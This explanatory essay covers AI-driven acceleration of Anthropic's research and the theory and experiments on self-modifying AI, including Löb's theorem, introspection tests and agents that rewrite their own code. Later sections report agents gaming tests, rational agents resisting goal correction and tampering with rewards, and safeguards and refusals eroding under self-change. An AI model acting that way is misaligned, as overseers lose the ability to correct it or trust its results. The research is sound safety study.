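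AI is likely to help most where a program can easily check the result, such as whether code runs faster. Choosing which problem to work on, or recognising that a promising approach has failed, is much harder to check. If models remain weak at these decisions, people will set the pace. Anthropic's models seem to be improving at them. In a company comparison that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Claude models released in 2025 made better research decisions than human researchers in 50 per cent of cases, and Claude Mythos Preview did so in 64 per cent in April 2026.

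Money could relieve some of these bottlenecks. More capable models bring in more revenue, which pays for the chips and data that improve the next models. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in a larger version of their model but expect it to work more slowly than the software loop, because it depends on sales, investment and construction. Local opposition can also block construction, and they cite a report that it led US developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

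### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic's June 2026 essay gives the company's most widely quoted measure of acceleration, the amount of code each engineer merges. That amount was roughly constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

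Anthropic acknowledges that this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it counts lines of code and not their quality. Even a correctly measured gain in engineering productivity would exceed the gain in research, because researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments and deciding what to do next.

Staff surveys have different problems. METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to automate research. METR found that the survey offered little evidence about the risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing of the questions could have influenced the replies. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but partly because of other evidence.

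People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced open-source programmers worked more slowly with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust self-reports, including the fourfold gain that underlies Cunningham and colleagues' 9 per cent figure.

### METR's estimate

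METR took a more direct approach in the autumn of 2026 by measuring how fast the models themselves were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power used for training, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

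The main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR fitted a trend to the models' scores and compared its slope since October 2025 with the slope from March 2024 to October 2025. These are the estimates that Bot Mutiny reports:

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
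| AECI, other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Anthropic progressed 1.9 times as fast as before, making nearly two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year. Unreleased models contribute to this result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier estimate was about 1.7 and that public models alone could suggest a single jump with Claude Mythos followed by progress at the usual rate.

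The 1.4 figure is harder to interpret. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case including those other models could hide real progress.

AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's claim is narrower because it covers "well-specified tasks", which have clear instructions and answers, and progress on messier work could be slower. Anthropic's benchmarks are also becoming saturated, with the best models scoring so highly that the tests barely distinguish between them.

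### What readers cannot check

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The missing material includes important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

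The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement on the quantities that Cunningham and colleagues would need for a better calibration. There is some reason to trust it. METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its conclusions depended on them, and it did. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. However, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR also acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

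Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's public risk report in August described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher figure as plausible but a lower one as more likely. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the July models had already crossed one of the company's early-warning thresholds.

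### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power wasn't the cause. It also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers reported "signs of life".

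Computing power for research is separate from computing power for training, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it deserves much of the credit. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45,

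and concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50 per cent. As a rough illustration, if labour and computing power grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 per cent of the effect in this model. Taking 55 per cent of METR's 80 per cent leaves 44.

Self-sustaining acceleration, as Cunningham and colleagues define it, has to continue without growth in outside inputs. A loop that works only while the company keeps adding chips doesn't meet that definition, because it will slow down when growth in the chip supply slows. AI could still fairly be credited with causing the acceleration, since it made the extra chips worth buying.

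In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggests a different explanation for the doubling: Anthropic may have got the same boost that OpenAI got from reasoning models a year earlier. These models learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI's progress on the ECI also sped up about twofold when it introduced them in 2024, and few people credited AI coding agents, because the agents of the time were too weak. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up until late 2025. Each company's curve appears to show one change of slope, with roughly steady progress before and after it.

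This explanation fits the public scores well and is consistent with METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. It doesn't explain why Anthropic's staff find Claude so useful, but Claude could be useful without being the main reason for the acceleration. METR credits AI with most of the current effect, but the evidence that led it to this view is redacted, so outsiders can't settle the matter.

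If AI caused most of the doubling, it must have multiplied the researchers' labour by far more than two. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Progress in capabilities comes from better methods and more computing power for training. If the two had contributed equally and only the methods sped up, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally, the rate of improvement is proportional to the square root of each, so tripling it through labour alone takes nine times as much labour.

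Allowing for uncertainty at each step, Cotra estimates that the required gain in labour is between 4 and 9. She suggests that the current figure may be about 10, because the faster pace has already used up easy ideas. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 from internal models. This is close to Cotra's figure, but she assumes that experiments got no more computing power than usual. If Tadepalli is right that they did, the required gain is smaller, and the staff's reports again look too high.

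### Will the acceleration compound?

A company whose rate of progress doubles and then holds steady has had one boost, and may not get a second. Under continuing acceleration, the rate keeps rising, as it did in the invented example with a total elasticity of 1.1, where growth got faster with every tenfold gain.

Cotra thinks a second is likely. As models improve, they should speed up researchers more, and the researchers should then improve the models sooner. A simple extrapolation of this trend leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that period. But Anthropic redacted the details of the bottleneck analysis, and the extrapolation assumes that each stage of the loop remains as strong as it has been recently.

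In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026), who made the case for rapid acceleration with Eth, considers those stages separately. He was most impressed by how much a moderate rise in the ECI had increased research labour, but was less sure that more labour would continue to mean more research. Progress had doubled without a shortage of computing power, which counts against the view that labour is of little use without more chips. Such a shortage could still arrive later, or the best new algorithms might need larger training runs. Davidson revised his estimate for the last stage, from research effort to better models, only slightly upward. He concludes that an intelligence explosion has become more likely but is "far from inevitable".

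Davidson's evidence against a strong bottleneck also depends on his assumption that the growth of computing power didn't speed up. If Anthropic greatly increased its computing power for experiments, as Tadepalli argues it had reason to, then the doubling is weak evidence of what would happen with a fixed supply. Publishing figures on the growth of research computing power would do more to settle this disagreement than another productivity survey.

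Lambert expects friction to keep the gains from compounding, but progress could still be fast. Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast even if the loop never becomes strong enough to accelerate by itself, and he doesn't think society could cope with that pace.

The effects outside the laboratories could take much longer. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that changes in people's habits and in organisations will set the pace more than the models' capabilities. They take the automation of AI research seriously, but they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Cunningham and colleagues' model allows for the same outcome, in which the narrow abilities that improve algorithms advance rapidly and the broader ones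 that matter to the economy advance more slowly. They cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 business executives, in which nine in ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three.

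## Can a system understand and trust its own changes?

As AI research speeds up, people have less time to examine each change, and more of the checking falls to the systems themselves. A system could check a change by reading a complete copy of its own code, predicting how it will behave afterwards, proving that its successor is safe, or reporting on its own internal states. A system can be perfect at one of these and hopeless at another. Copying code is easy, but theorems from the mid-twentieth century limit prediction and proof. Most of what we know about reporting internal states comes from recent experiments on language models.

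### Holding a complete copy of the code

It might seem that a program can't contain its own full description, because the description would need to contain a description of itself, and so on forever. The way out is to use one piece of text twice:

> Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

A program can print its own code. In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved a more general result, the recursion theorem. For any computable procedure F that turns one program into another, some program e behaves exactly as F(e) does. It follows that whatever a program can do with a piece of code, such as count its lines or look for mistakes in it, some program can do with its own code.

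A copy of the code leaves out what the running system is doing at any moment. *Embedded World-Models*, from MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute), explains why an agent can't have a complete self-model. The agent is part of the world, so to model the world in every detail it would have to model itself in every detail, and that self-model would be as big as the whole agent.

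Size already makes it hard for a language model to read its own weights. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, while a prompt of a million tokens holds roughly four megabytes of text. The model could keep a copy of its weights in a file and run programs on it, but reading the file through once would take about half a million such prompts, and the model would understand little of the numbers. A complete copy is therefore nearly useless to an agent that retrains its weights, but useful to one that rewrites its scaffold, because a scaffold of a few thousand lines fits into a single prompt.

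### Predicting its own behaviour

No program can correctly predict, for every agent and every proposed change, whether the agent will accept the change. If such a predictor, P, existed, someone could write an agent, D, that obtains its own code, runs P on that code and the proposed change, and does the opposite of what P predicts. P would then be wrong about D whichever answer it gave. P can be part of D's own code, so D can't correctly predict itself either. Simulating itself wouldn't help D, because the simulated D would begin by simulating another D, and none of them would ever reach an answer.

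The argument depends on an agent that acts against the prediction, which most programs don't do. Suppose a coding agent accepts every change that raises its score. If a search tool takes it from 90 repaired bugs to 97, the agent can correctly predict that it will accept the tool. A real system would resemble D only if it learned of the prediction and had a reason to depart from it, as a player might if an opponent could also see the prediction.

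A more practical limit applies when the successor is smarter than the system that has to approve it. A weak chess player can't reliably predict a strong program's next move, because anyone who could would play as well as the program. But the weak player can be confident that the program will win. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call this the Vingean principle, after Vernor Vinge, in a paper that MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces. They conclude that a self-improving agent has to reason about its successors abstractly. It needs grounds for trusting them that don't depend on knowing what they will do.

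### What Rice's theorem rules out

A universal checker that could correctly classify the code of any proposed successor as safe or unsafe would supply such grounds. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no such checker can exist. He showed that for any property of input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property.

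In the shop agent's case, suppose a checker could always determine whether a program would ever output a customer's card number. For any program M, we could write a new program that runs M silently and then outputs the card number. The new program is unsafe exactly when M eventually finishes. The checker could therefore determine, for every program, whether it eventually finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this, so the checker cannot exist.

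Rice's theorem rules out only a checker that gives a correct answer about every program. It doesn't make safe self-modification impossible, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. A checker that may also answer "don't know" can be useful without ever passing an unsafe program, as long as the system treats that answer as a rejection. Engineers can also prove particular programs correct. In 2009, the developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C, published a machine-checked proof of its correctness.

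The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real computers. But even a machine with only 300 bits of memory has about 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so checking them one by one is impossible in practice.

A system can avoid much of the difficulty by requiring whoever proposes a change to supply a proof, since computers can routinely check a finished proof even if it was hard to find. Amin recommends this in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* for reflective programs, which can inspect and modify themselves. These programs have been hard to analyze in advance because the meaning of their code can change while they run. If every modification must come with a proof, people can prove properties of the whole system despite the changes. Amin argues that progress in verification and language models makes the idea worth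 revisiting.

### The Löbian obstacle

A Gödel machine also accepts only proved changes, but it may replace its proof checker too. Its successor will then make its own decisions based on proofs that nobody has seen yet. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied whether an agent could approve such a successor. They use "tiling" for agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, which approve others in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. Their most straightforward formal model ran into a difficulty they named the Löbian obstacle, after a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955.

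Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, derive the obstacle for an agent with two parts. A suggester proposes an action, together with a proof in some formal theory T that the action is at least as good as a default, such as doing nothing. A verifier checks the proof, and the agent takes the action if the proof is valid and the default otherwise. The suggester can be clever and untrustworthy, because the agent never acts on a proposal without a valid proof. Anyone who believes that everything T proves is true can conclude that the agent will do at least as well as the default.

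Suppose the proposed action is to install a successor of the same kind that runs twice as fast and checks proofs in a theory T′. The agent then has to reason as follows:

1. It needs a proof in T that the successor's actions will be at least as good as the default.
2. It can't go through those actions one by one, because it doesn't know what they will be.
3. It can see from the successor's code that the successor will depart from the default only when T′ proves that the departure is at least as good.
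4. To get from "T′ proves it" to "it is true", the agent needs a general principle. If □φ means "T′ proves φ", then T must prove □φ → φ for every statement φ of the relevant kind.
5. If the successor keeps the same theory, T′ is T, and T has to prove this principle about itself.

Löb's theorem blocks the last step. A theory T can prove □φ → φ, the statement that φ is true if T proves it, only if T already proves φ.

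The theorem follows quickly from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this strength can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and let T′ be T with the added assumption that φ is false. Then T′ proves that T doesn't prove φ. But T′ is inconsistent only if T proves φ, so T′ proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, T′ must be inconsistent, and therefore T proves φ.

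For the two-part agent, φ can be the statement that every possible action is at least as good as the default. If T proved that φ is true whenever T proves φ, then T would prove φ, and the verifier would approve any action, including deleting every customer's files. If T is an ordinary trusted theory such as ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, the argument stops at step 5. The agent then can't justify even a successor that differs from it only in speed.

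Fallenstein and Soares point out a further problem for a Gödel machine. It must prove that switching to new code is better than keeping the old code, so it needs an upper limit on how well the old code would do. If the machine's theory were inconsistent, the old code could prove anything and might happen to install the best possible policy. The machine can't prove that its theory is consistent, so it can't rule this out or show that any particular switch is better. Schmidhuber's relaxed target theorem, which replaces ">" with "≥", needs the same upper limit.

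### The danger of too much trust

An agent that assumed its successors were right would have the opposite problem. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is for a button to be pressed at some point. At each step it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it faces the same choice again with the same code. The agent reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will be pressed anyway. Either way the goal is met, so it waits. Every later version reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed.

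They call this the procrastination paradox. An agent limited to ZFC avoids it only because it can't prove that its next version is trustworthy, so it presses the button itself. Any way around the Löbian obstacle must therefore let the agent trust its successors enough to approve good ones, but not so much that it leaves every job to them.

### Ways round the obstacle

One option is to let each successor use a weaker theory. Start with ZFC as T₀, and let each theory Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the principle that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can trust a successor that uses T₆, which can trust one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites, the agent uses T₀ and can't justify another. Fallenstein and Soares find this unsatisfactory, although designers could start at T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ and get a million rewrites. The agent would still lose some proving power each time, and it could never justify a successor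 as strong as itself.

Fallenstein and Soares find more promise in a 2013 result of Fallenstein's, which gives an infinite sequence of theories that prove only true statements. Each theory can prove that the next is reliable, so an agent can justify any number of rewrites. However, these proofs of reliability cover only statements that a computer could refute by finding a single counterexample. "At no time does the AI destroy the world" qualifies if the environment is computable, because one bad moment would refute it, but "The button gets pressed eventually" doesn't, because no amount of waiting would refute it. Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to total reward by giving later rewards less and less weight, so that everything beyond some date can change the total only slightly.

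Real machines also have limited time. A machine that will never check a proof longer than a billion symbols needs to trust only proofs up to that length, and a theory can prove that it contains no contradiction that short. But this proof has to get longer as the length limit rises, and a version of Löb's theorem applies to reasoners with limited resources. The obstacle becomes the amount of computation required, which may be large.

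Another approach replaces proof with probability. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically, but Armstrong didn't show that such agents would preserve their properties from one version to the next. Demski and colleagues sketch results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility under versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made its observations. However, Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier probabilistic system, by Paul Christiano and colleagues, fell into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems.

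Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published in 2016, is the best-developed theory of how a machine could assign reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved. It treats the probability of a statement as the price of a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true. Every day, its algorithm sets prices so that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

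The algorithm comes to give a probability near 1 to the claim that its axioms will produce no contradiction within any computable number of steps. It also learns to trust its future prices. Roughly, if it supposes that it will later give a statement a probability of at least 90 per cent, it gives the statement about that much now. This is close to the self-trust that the Löbian agent lacked, but it is probabilistic rather than certain. The guarantees hold only in the long run, with no limit on how wrong the prices may be on a given day, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. It also only assigns probabilities, so an agent would still need a rule for deciding which rewrites to accept.

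The least ambitious option is to forbid the agent from changing its verifier. The agent then has to prove only that a change leaves the verifier in place, which is an ordinary fact about code, and the designers vouch for the verifier themselves. Wu and colleagues restrict the Statistical Gödel Machine in this way. The restriction rules out any improvement to the verifier, and the system never establishes for itself that the arrangement is sound.

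### Does the obstacle matter to systems that test?

The Darwin Gödel Machine tests a new version of itself on some tasks and keeps the old one in its archive. Like the other language-model agents that rewrite their own code, it doesn't base its trust in a new version on a general principle about proofs, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply. People also make plans that depend on what they will think next year, even though they can't prove their own consistency.

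Fallenstein and Soares accept that real agents won't reason about the physical world through formal logic, but they still expect a self-improving system to use some logic when it needs very high confidence in a property of its successor's code. This is plausible because such a system may make many changes. If each change has a one-in-a-million chance of doing irreversible damage, a system that makes a million changes has about a 63 per cent chance of doing such damage at least once, and no practical test can detect a risk that small in a single change. A formal proof is much less useful for a system that makes a hundred changes and can undo each one.

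They also argue that trouble with self-reference will have counterparts in systems that don't use proofs. Their best example is the procrastination paradox, because its informal version uses no formal logic. An agent told to tidy its test suite "at some point" could leave the job to its successor in the same way, though a test with a deadline would catch this. The Löbian obstacle limits formal certainty and gives little reason to expect repeated testing to fail. However, a successor can pass every test and still act badly in a situation that no test covered. A system that could look inside itself might notice some of those problems.

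### What language models can report about themselves

If a coding agent trains on its own repairs, its weights change in ways that it can't read. It might still be able to report what changed, but a fluent answer would prove little, because language models are trained on many human descriptions of inner life and can imitate them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) avoids this problem by inserting a known state into the model and checking whether the model reports it.

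To plant a state, Lindsey first gives the model the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a word such as "dust", and records its activations, the temporary numbers a network computes as it processes text. Subtracting the average activations for other words leaves a pattern that stands for dust. Lindsey then adds this pattern to the activations while the model answers a different prompt. In that prompt, Lindsey tells the model that researchers may inject a "thought", and asks whether it detects one and what the thought is about.

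An answer counts as a success only if it makes sense, names the right concept, and reports detecting something before it mentions the concept. The order matters because a model that has just written "dust" for no reason could infer from its own words that something was odd. With injections at the most effective strength, about two-thirds of the way through the network, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials across 50 concepts. It never claimed to detect an injection in 100 trials without one.

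Lindsey also tested some more mundane explanations. Injections did not make the model more inclined to answer "yes" to unrelated questions to which the answer was "no", which suggests that a general bias towards "yes" did not explain its claims of detection. Another possibility was that the pattern made the model more likely to talk about dust, and that claiming to detect something was the easiest way to bring it up. But the success rate was still 18 per cent when the prompt allowed the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing.

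In one failed trial, Lindsey injected the concept "ocean", and the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained "calm and undisturbed". Stronger injections made the model lose track of the question and talk as if the concept were real. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection. Even successful trials are evidence only that the model detected and named the concept. When the model adds that the thought felt intrusive or vivid, that description may be made up.

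Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on whether a model can recognise its own actions. Lindsey put the word "bread" into the model's answer where it made no sense, then asked the model about it. Claude Opus 4.1 called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the pattern for bread into the activations before that point, the model accepted the word as intended. The model was apparently checking its earlier internal state to decide whether the word was its own. Someone able to alter that state can therefore get a model to accept as its own an action it never chose.

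*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) later replicated the injection experiment in large open-source models, confirming the basic effect but supporting a narrower interpretation of it. The models could detect that something was wrong even when they couldn't reliably identify the injected concept, and they tended to make up common, concrete concepts. Lindsey may have seen the same tendency in a version of Claude Opus 4 trained to refuse less often. This version sometimes reported thoughts that nobody had injected, and its most frequent answers were "apple" and "elephant".

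Uzay Macar, Li Yang and colleagues studied the mechanism in open-weight models in 2026, with Lindsey as one of their advisers. They found modest detection rates and no false positives across several kinds of prompt and dialogue. Models trained only to predict text lacked the ability. It appeared during later training on pairs of better and worse answers, and was strongest when the model played its usual role of assistant. Since training can create the ability, further training could presumably strengthen or remove it, and a system that retrains itself might do either by accident.

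These experiments suggest that a model's self-reports might reveal that something is wrong, but can't yet be relied on to identify what. The experiments also disturbed the models only briefly, whereas a change to the weights lasts. After retraining, a model may have no record of how it worked before, so its self-reports could describe the new state as normal. Lindsey cites earlier studies in which models showed some ability to describe tendencies they had learned in training, which is closer to what a self-improving system would need. Lindsey tested models from 2025 or earlier. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, then the most capable, did best, so current models may do better.

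### Reading code instead of running it

A model can read changes to a scaffold directly. ELITE tests how much a model can accomplish this way, because it combines fixes from several working copies into each successor without scoring any of them on tasks. In one round, two of the copies had each repaired half of a faulty command tool. One reported a command's failure code but stalled on long output, while the other read long output but omitted the code. The model identified the repairs as compatible and wrote a version with both, which returned all 100,000 lines of a test output and the correct failure code.

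Ren and colleagues developed agents with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model and froze them before testing them on two other benchmarks. The figures are averages over three runs, except those for the first agent and the last row.

| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
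| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE without its automatic checks | 59.4% | 51.3% | 45.3% |
| Keep the copy that scores best on 30 Pro tasks | 91.7% | 70.0% | 62.0% |

The two Gödel machines chose their changes using results on the same 60 Pro tasks that supply their scores in the first column. They gained almost nothing on the other benchmarks, which suggests that much of their improvement was specific to those tasks. ELITE received no scores from any of the three benchmarks during its search, yet improved on all of them. Its gains outside Pro were small in absolute terms, at fewer than five extra tasks out of 50 on Verified and fewer than three on Polyglot. The method also improved an established agent running Claude Opus 5.5, raising its scores from 71.7 to 83.3 per cent on Pro, from 70 to 78 on Verified and from 72 to 78 on Polyglot.

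One run shows how well the model judged its own changes. In the first round that produced an accepted successor, six of the seven copies scored between 76.7 and 83.3 per cent on Pro, while the seventh scored 3.3. The combined version scored 81.7, so either the checks or the model's reading kept the seventh copy's fault out of it. Over ten rounds, the system accepted five successors and finished at 86.7 per cent, but two of the five were worse than the versions they replaced. The model had expected both to be improvements, and both had passed the checks.

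This is strong evidence that a model can recognise good changes to a scaffold by reading them, but weaker evidence that it understands itself, because it reads the scaffold as it would read anyone's software and ELITE doesn't require it to know how its own weights will respond. Reading could also get harder as code accumulates, as it did in AIDE², where one added rule never affected which solution the agent picked. A short test on fresh tasks after each round might have caught the two bad successors. If ELITE used the result only to reject a successor that had clearly got worse, and never to choose among the copies, it would have less opportunity to overfit than the two Gödel machines did.

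## Do goals and safeguards survive repeated self-change?

A benchmark can reveal that a successor solves fewer tasks than the version it replaced, as two of ELITE's successors did. A change in what the system is trying to do or refuses to do is harder to notice if performance stays the same. Some theorists expect a capable system to guard its own goals against such changes, but in experiments with language-model agents, safeguards have often weakened as the agents changed themselves.

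### Why a system might protect its goals

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system has a reason to preserve its goals. Suppose an agent that wants only to win chess games could change itself to want to collect stamps instead. It would then win fewer games, which is a bad outcome by its present goal, so it leaves the goal alone. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists goal preservation under self-preservation, because by the current system's goals, a successor with different goals is almost as bad as no successor.

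Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, formalised the argument and found that it holds only for agents with a particular design. Their agents maximise a utility function and can replace it at any time. Whether an agent replaces it depends on whether it judges the future by its present utility function or by the one it will have then, and on whether it foresees how the change will affect its behaviour.

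One of their examples is a chess agent that finds a bug in the program it plays through. The bug lets it replace its utility function with one that gives full marks whatever happens. To add some invented numbers, suppose it has 10 games left, gets one point per win, and expects to win 6. With the new function it would have no reason to play well and would win only 1. The three types of agent that Everitt and colleagues define would value the options as follows:

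| Agent | How it judges the future | Value of keeping the old function | Value of installing the new one | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the function it will have then | 6 | 10 | Installs it |
| Ignorant | By its present function, assuming it will play as well as before | 6 | 6 | No preference |
| Realistic | By its present function, expecting to play badly | 6 | 1 | Refuses |

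The hedonistic agent gives itself a perfect score and stops playing properly. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving to keep receiving that score. The ignorant agent might install the new function by accident, because it sees no difference between the options. Only the realistic agent behaves as Omohundro expected. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, all its later versions will also choose optimally by the original utility function. It can still rewrite itself, for example to run faster. A Gödel machine judges its rewrites much as a realistic agent does.

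The realistic agent also has drawbacks. If its designers gave it the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct the mistake. If they meant it to learn its goals gradually from people, it has a reason to switch off the learning, since its later goals would differ from its current ones. The theorem covers only changes to the agent itself. The chess agent could leave its utility function alone and tamper with the chess program to make it report wins that never happened.

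### When an agent chooses slightly badly

The theorem assumes that the agent always picks the best option. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if it sometimes picks an option that is slightly worse. Their agents discount the future, so a reward that arrives one step later counts for only γ times as much, where γ is a little below 1. If an agent's choices can fall short of the best by up to ε, its loss at step t can be as large as

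min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)).

The second term is the most the agent could earn from then on, at one point per step. The first term grows because self-modification lets an agent postpone the damage. A change that does great harm in the distant future looks almost harmless today, so an agent that tolerates small errors might accept it.

With γ at 0.99, the agent can earn at most 100 points. If ε is 1 point, the worst possible loss is 2.7 points after 100 steps, about 10 after 230, and all 100 after 460. An agent with slightly wrong values but perfect choices doesn't deteriorate like this. If its utility function is off by at most 0.01 per step, it loses at most 2 of the 100 points, whether or not it can modify itself.

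These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't expect every such agent to do so badly. They also assume that the agent can make any change at any time and that nobody corrects it. But the result shows that the guarantee for perfect agents doesn't carry over to nearly perfect ones.

### Why current systems may not fit the theory

Most current self-improving agents accept changes without comparing possible futures. The coding agent keeps any edit that raises its score on 200 bugs. Suppose it normally asks for permission before deleting files, and an edit removes that step, giving it time to repair one more bug. The score rises and doesn't measure whether the agent asks permission, so the agent keeps the edit. It is closest to the ignorant agent, which was indifferent to a change whose effects it didn't consider.

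Self-change can also fail to improve the property being measured, even when the score is high. *Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that one of the machine's agents scored highly on a test for a fault without fixing the fault, and that such gaming was more common when the agents could see the checks.

A system that also rewrites its improver can lose the safeguards in its rule for accepting changes. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, points out that a revised improver may relax that rule or explore changes the old one excluded. People would therefore have to recheck any guarantee after each revision of the improver.

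### How small losses compound

Suppose each change preserves 99 per cent of an agent's remaining safe behaviour, perhaps measured as the share of harmful requests it refuses. After n changes, the agent retains 0.99ⁿ of its original safe behaviour, which is about 90 per cent after 10 changes, 50 per cent after 69, and 37 per cent after 100.

This calculation assumes that each change does separate damage, at a constant rate, and that nothing repairs it. If 100 changes all weakened the same one per cent of the agent's behaviour, the total loss would be only one per cent. If one change removed a safeguard that everything else depended on, the agent could lose far more than one per cent at once. The formula also can't describe a property that improves.

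### Losses through four kinds of change

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for safety losses in agents that changed their own model, memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps an agent follows). They call such losses "misevolution".

| What changed | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Safety benchmarks after training on self-generated tasks | – | Lower in every model tested |
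| Memory | Refusal of requests for harmful code | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Tools | Unsafe results when an agent reused a tool it had made | No comparison | 65.5% on average |
| Workflow | Refusal of requests for harmful code | 36.3% | 5.6% |

The memory result came from a coding agent that spent three rounds solving ordinary software problems and saving strategies to memory, with no change to its model's weights. The share of harmful requests it carried out rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. The refusal rate fell by more than that, so many of the requests it no longer refused didn't lead to working harmful code.

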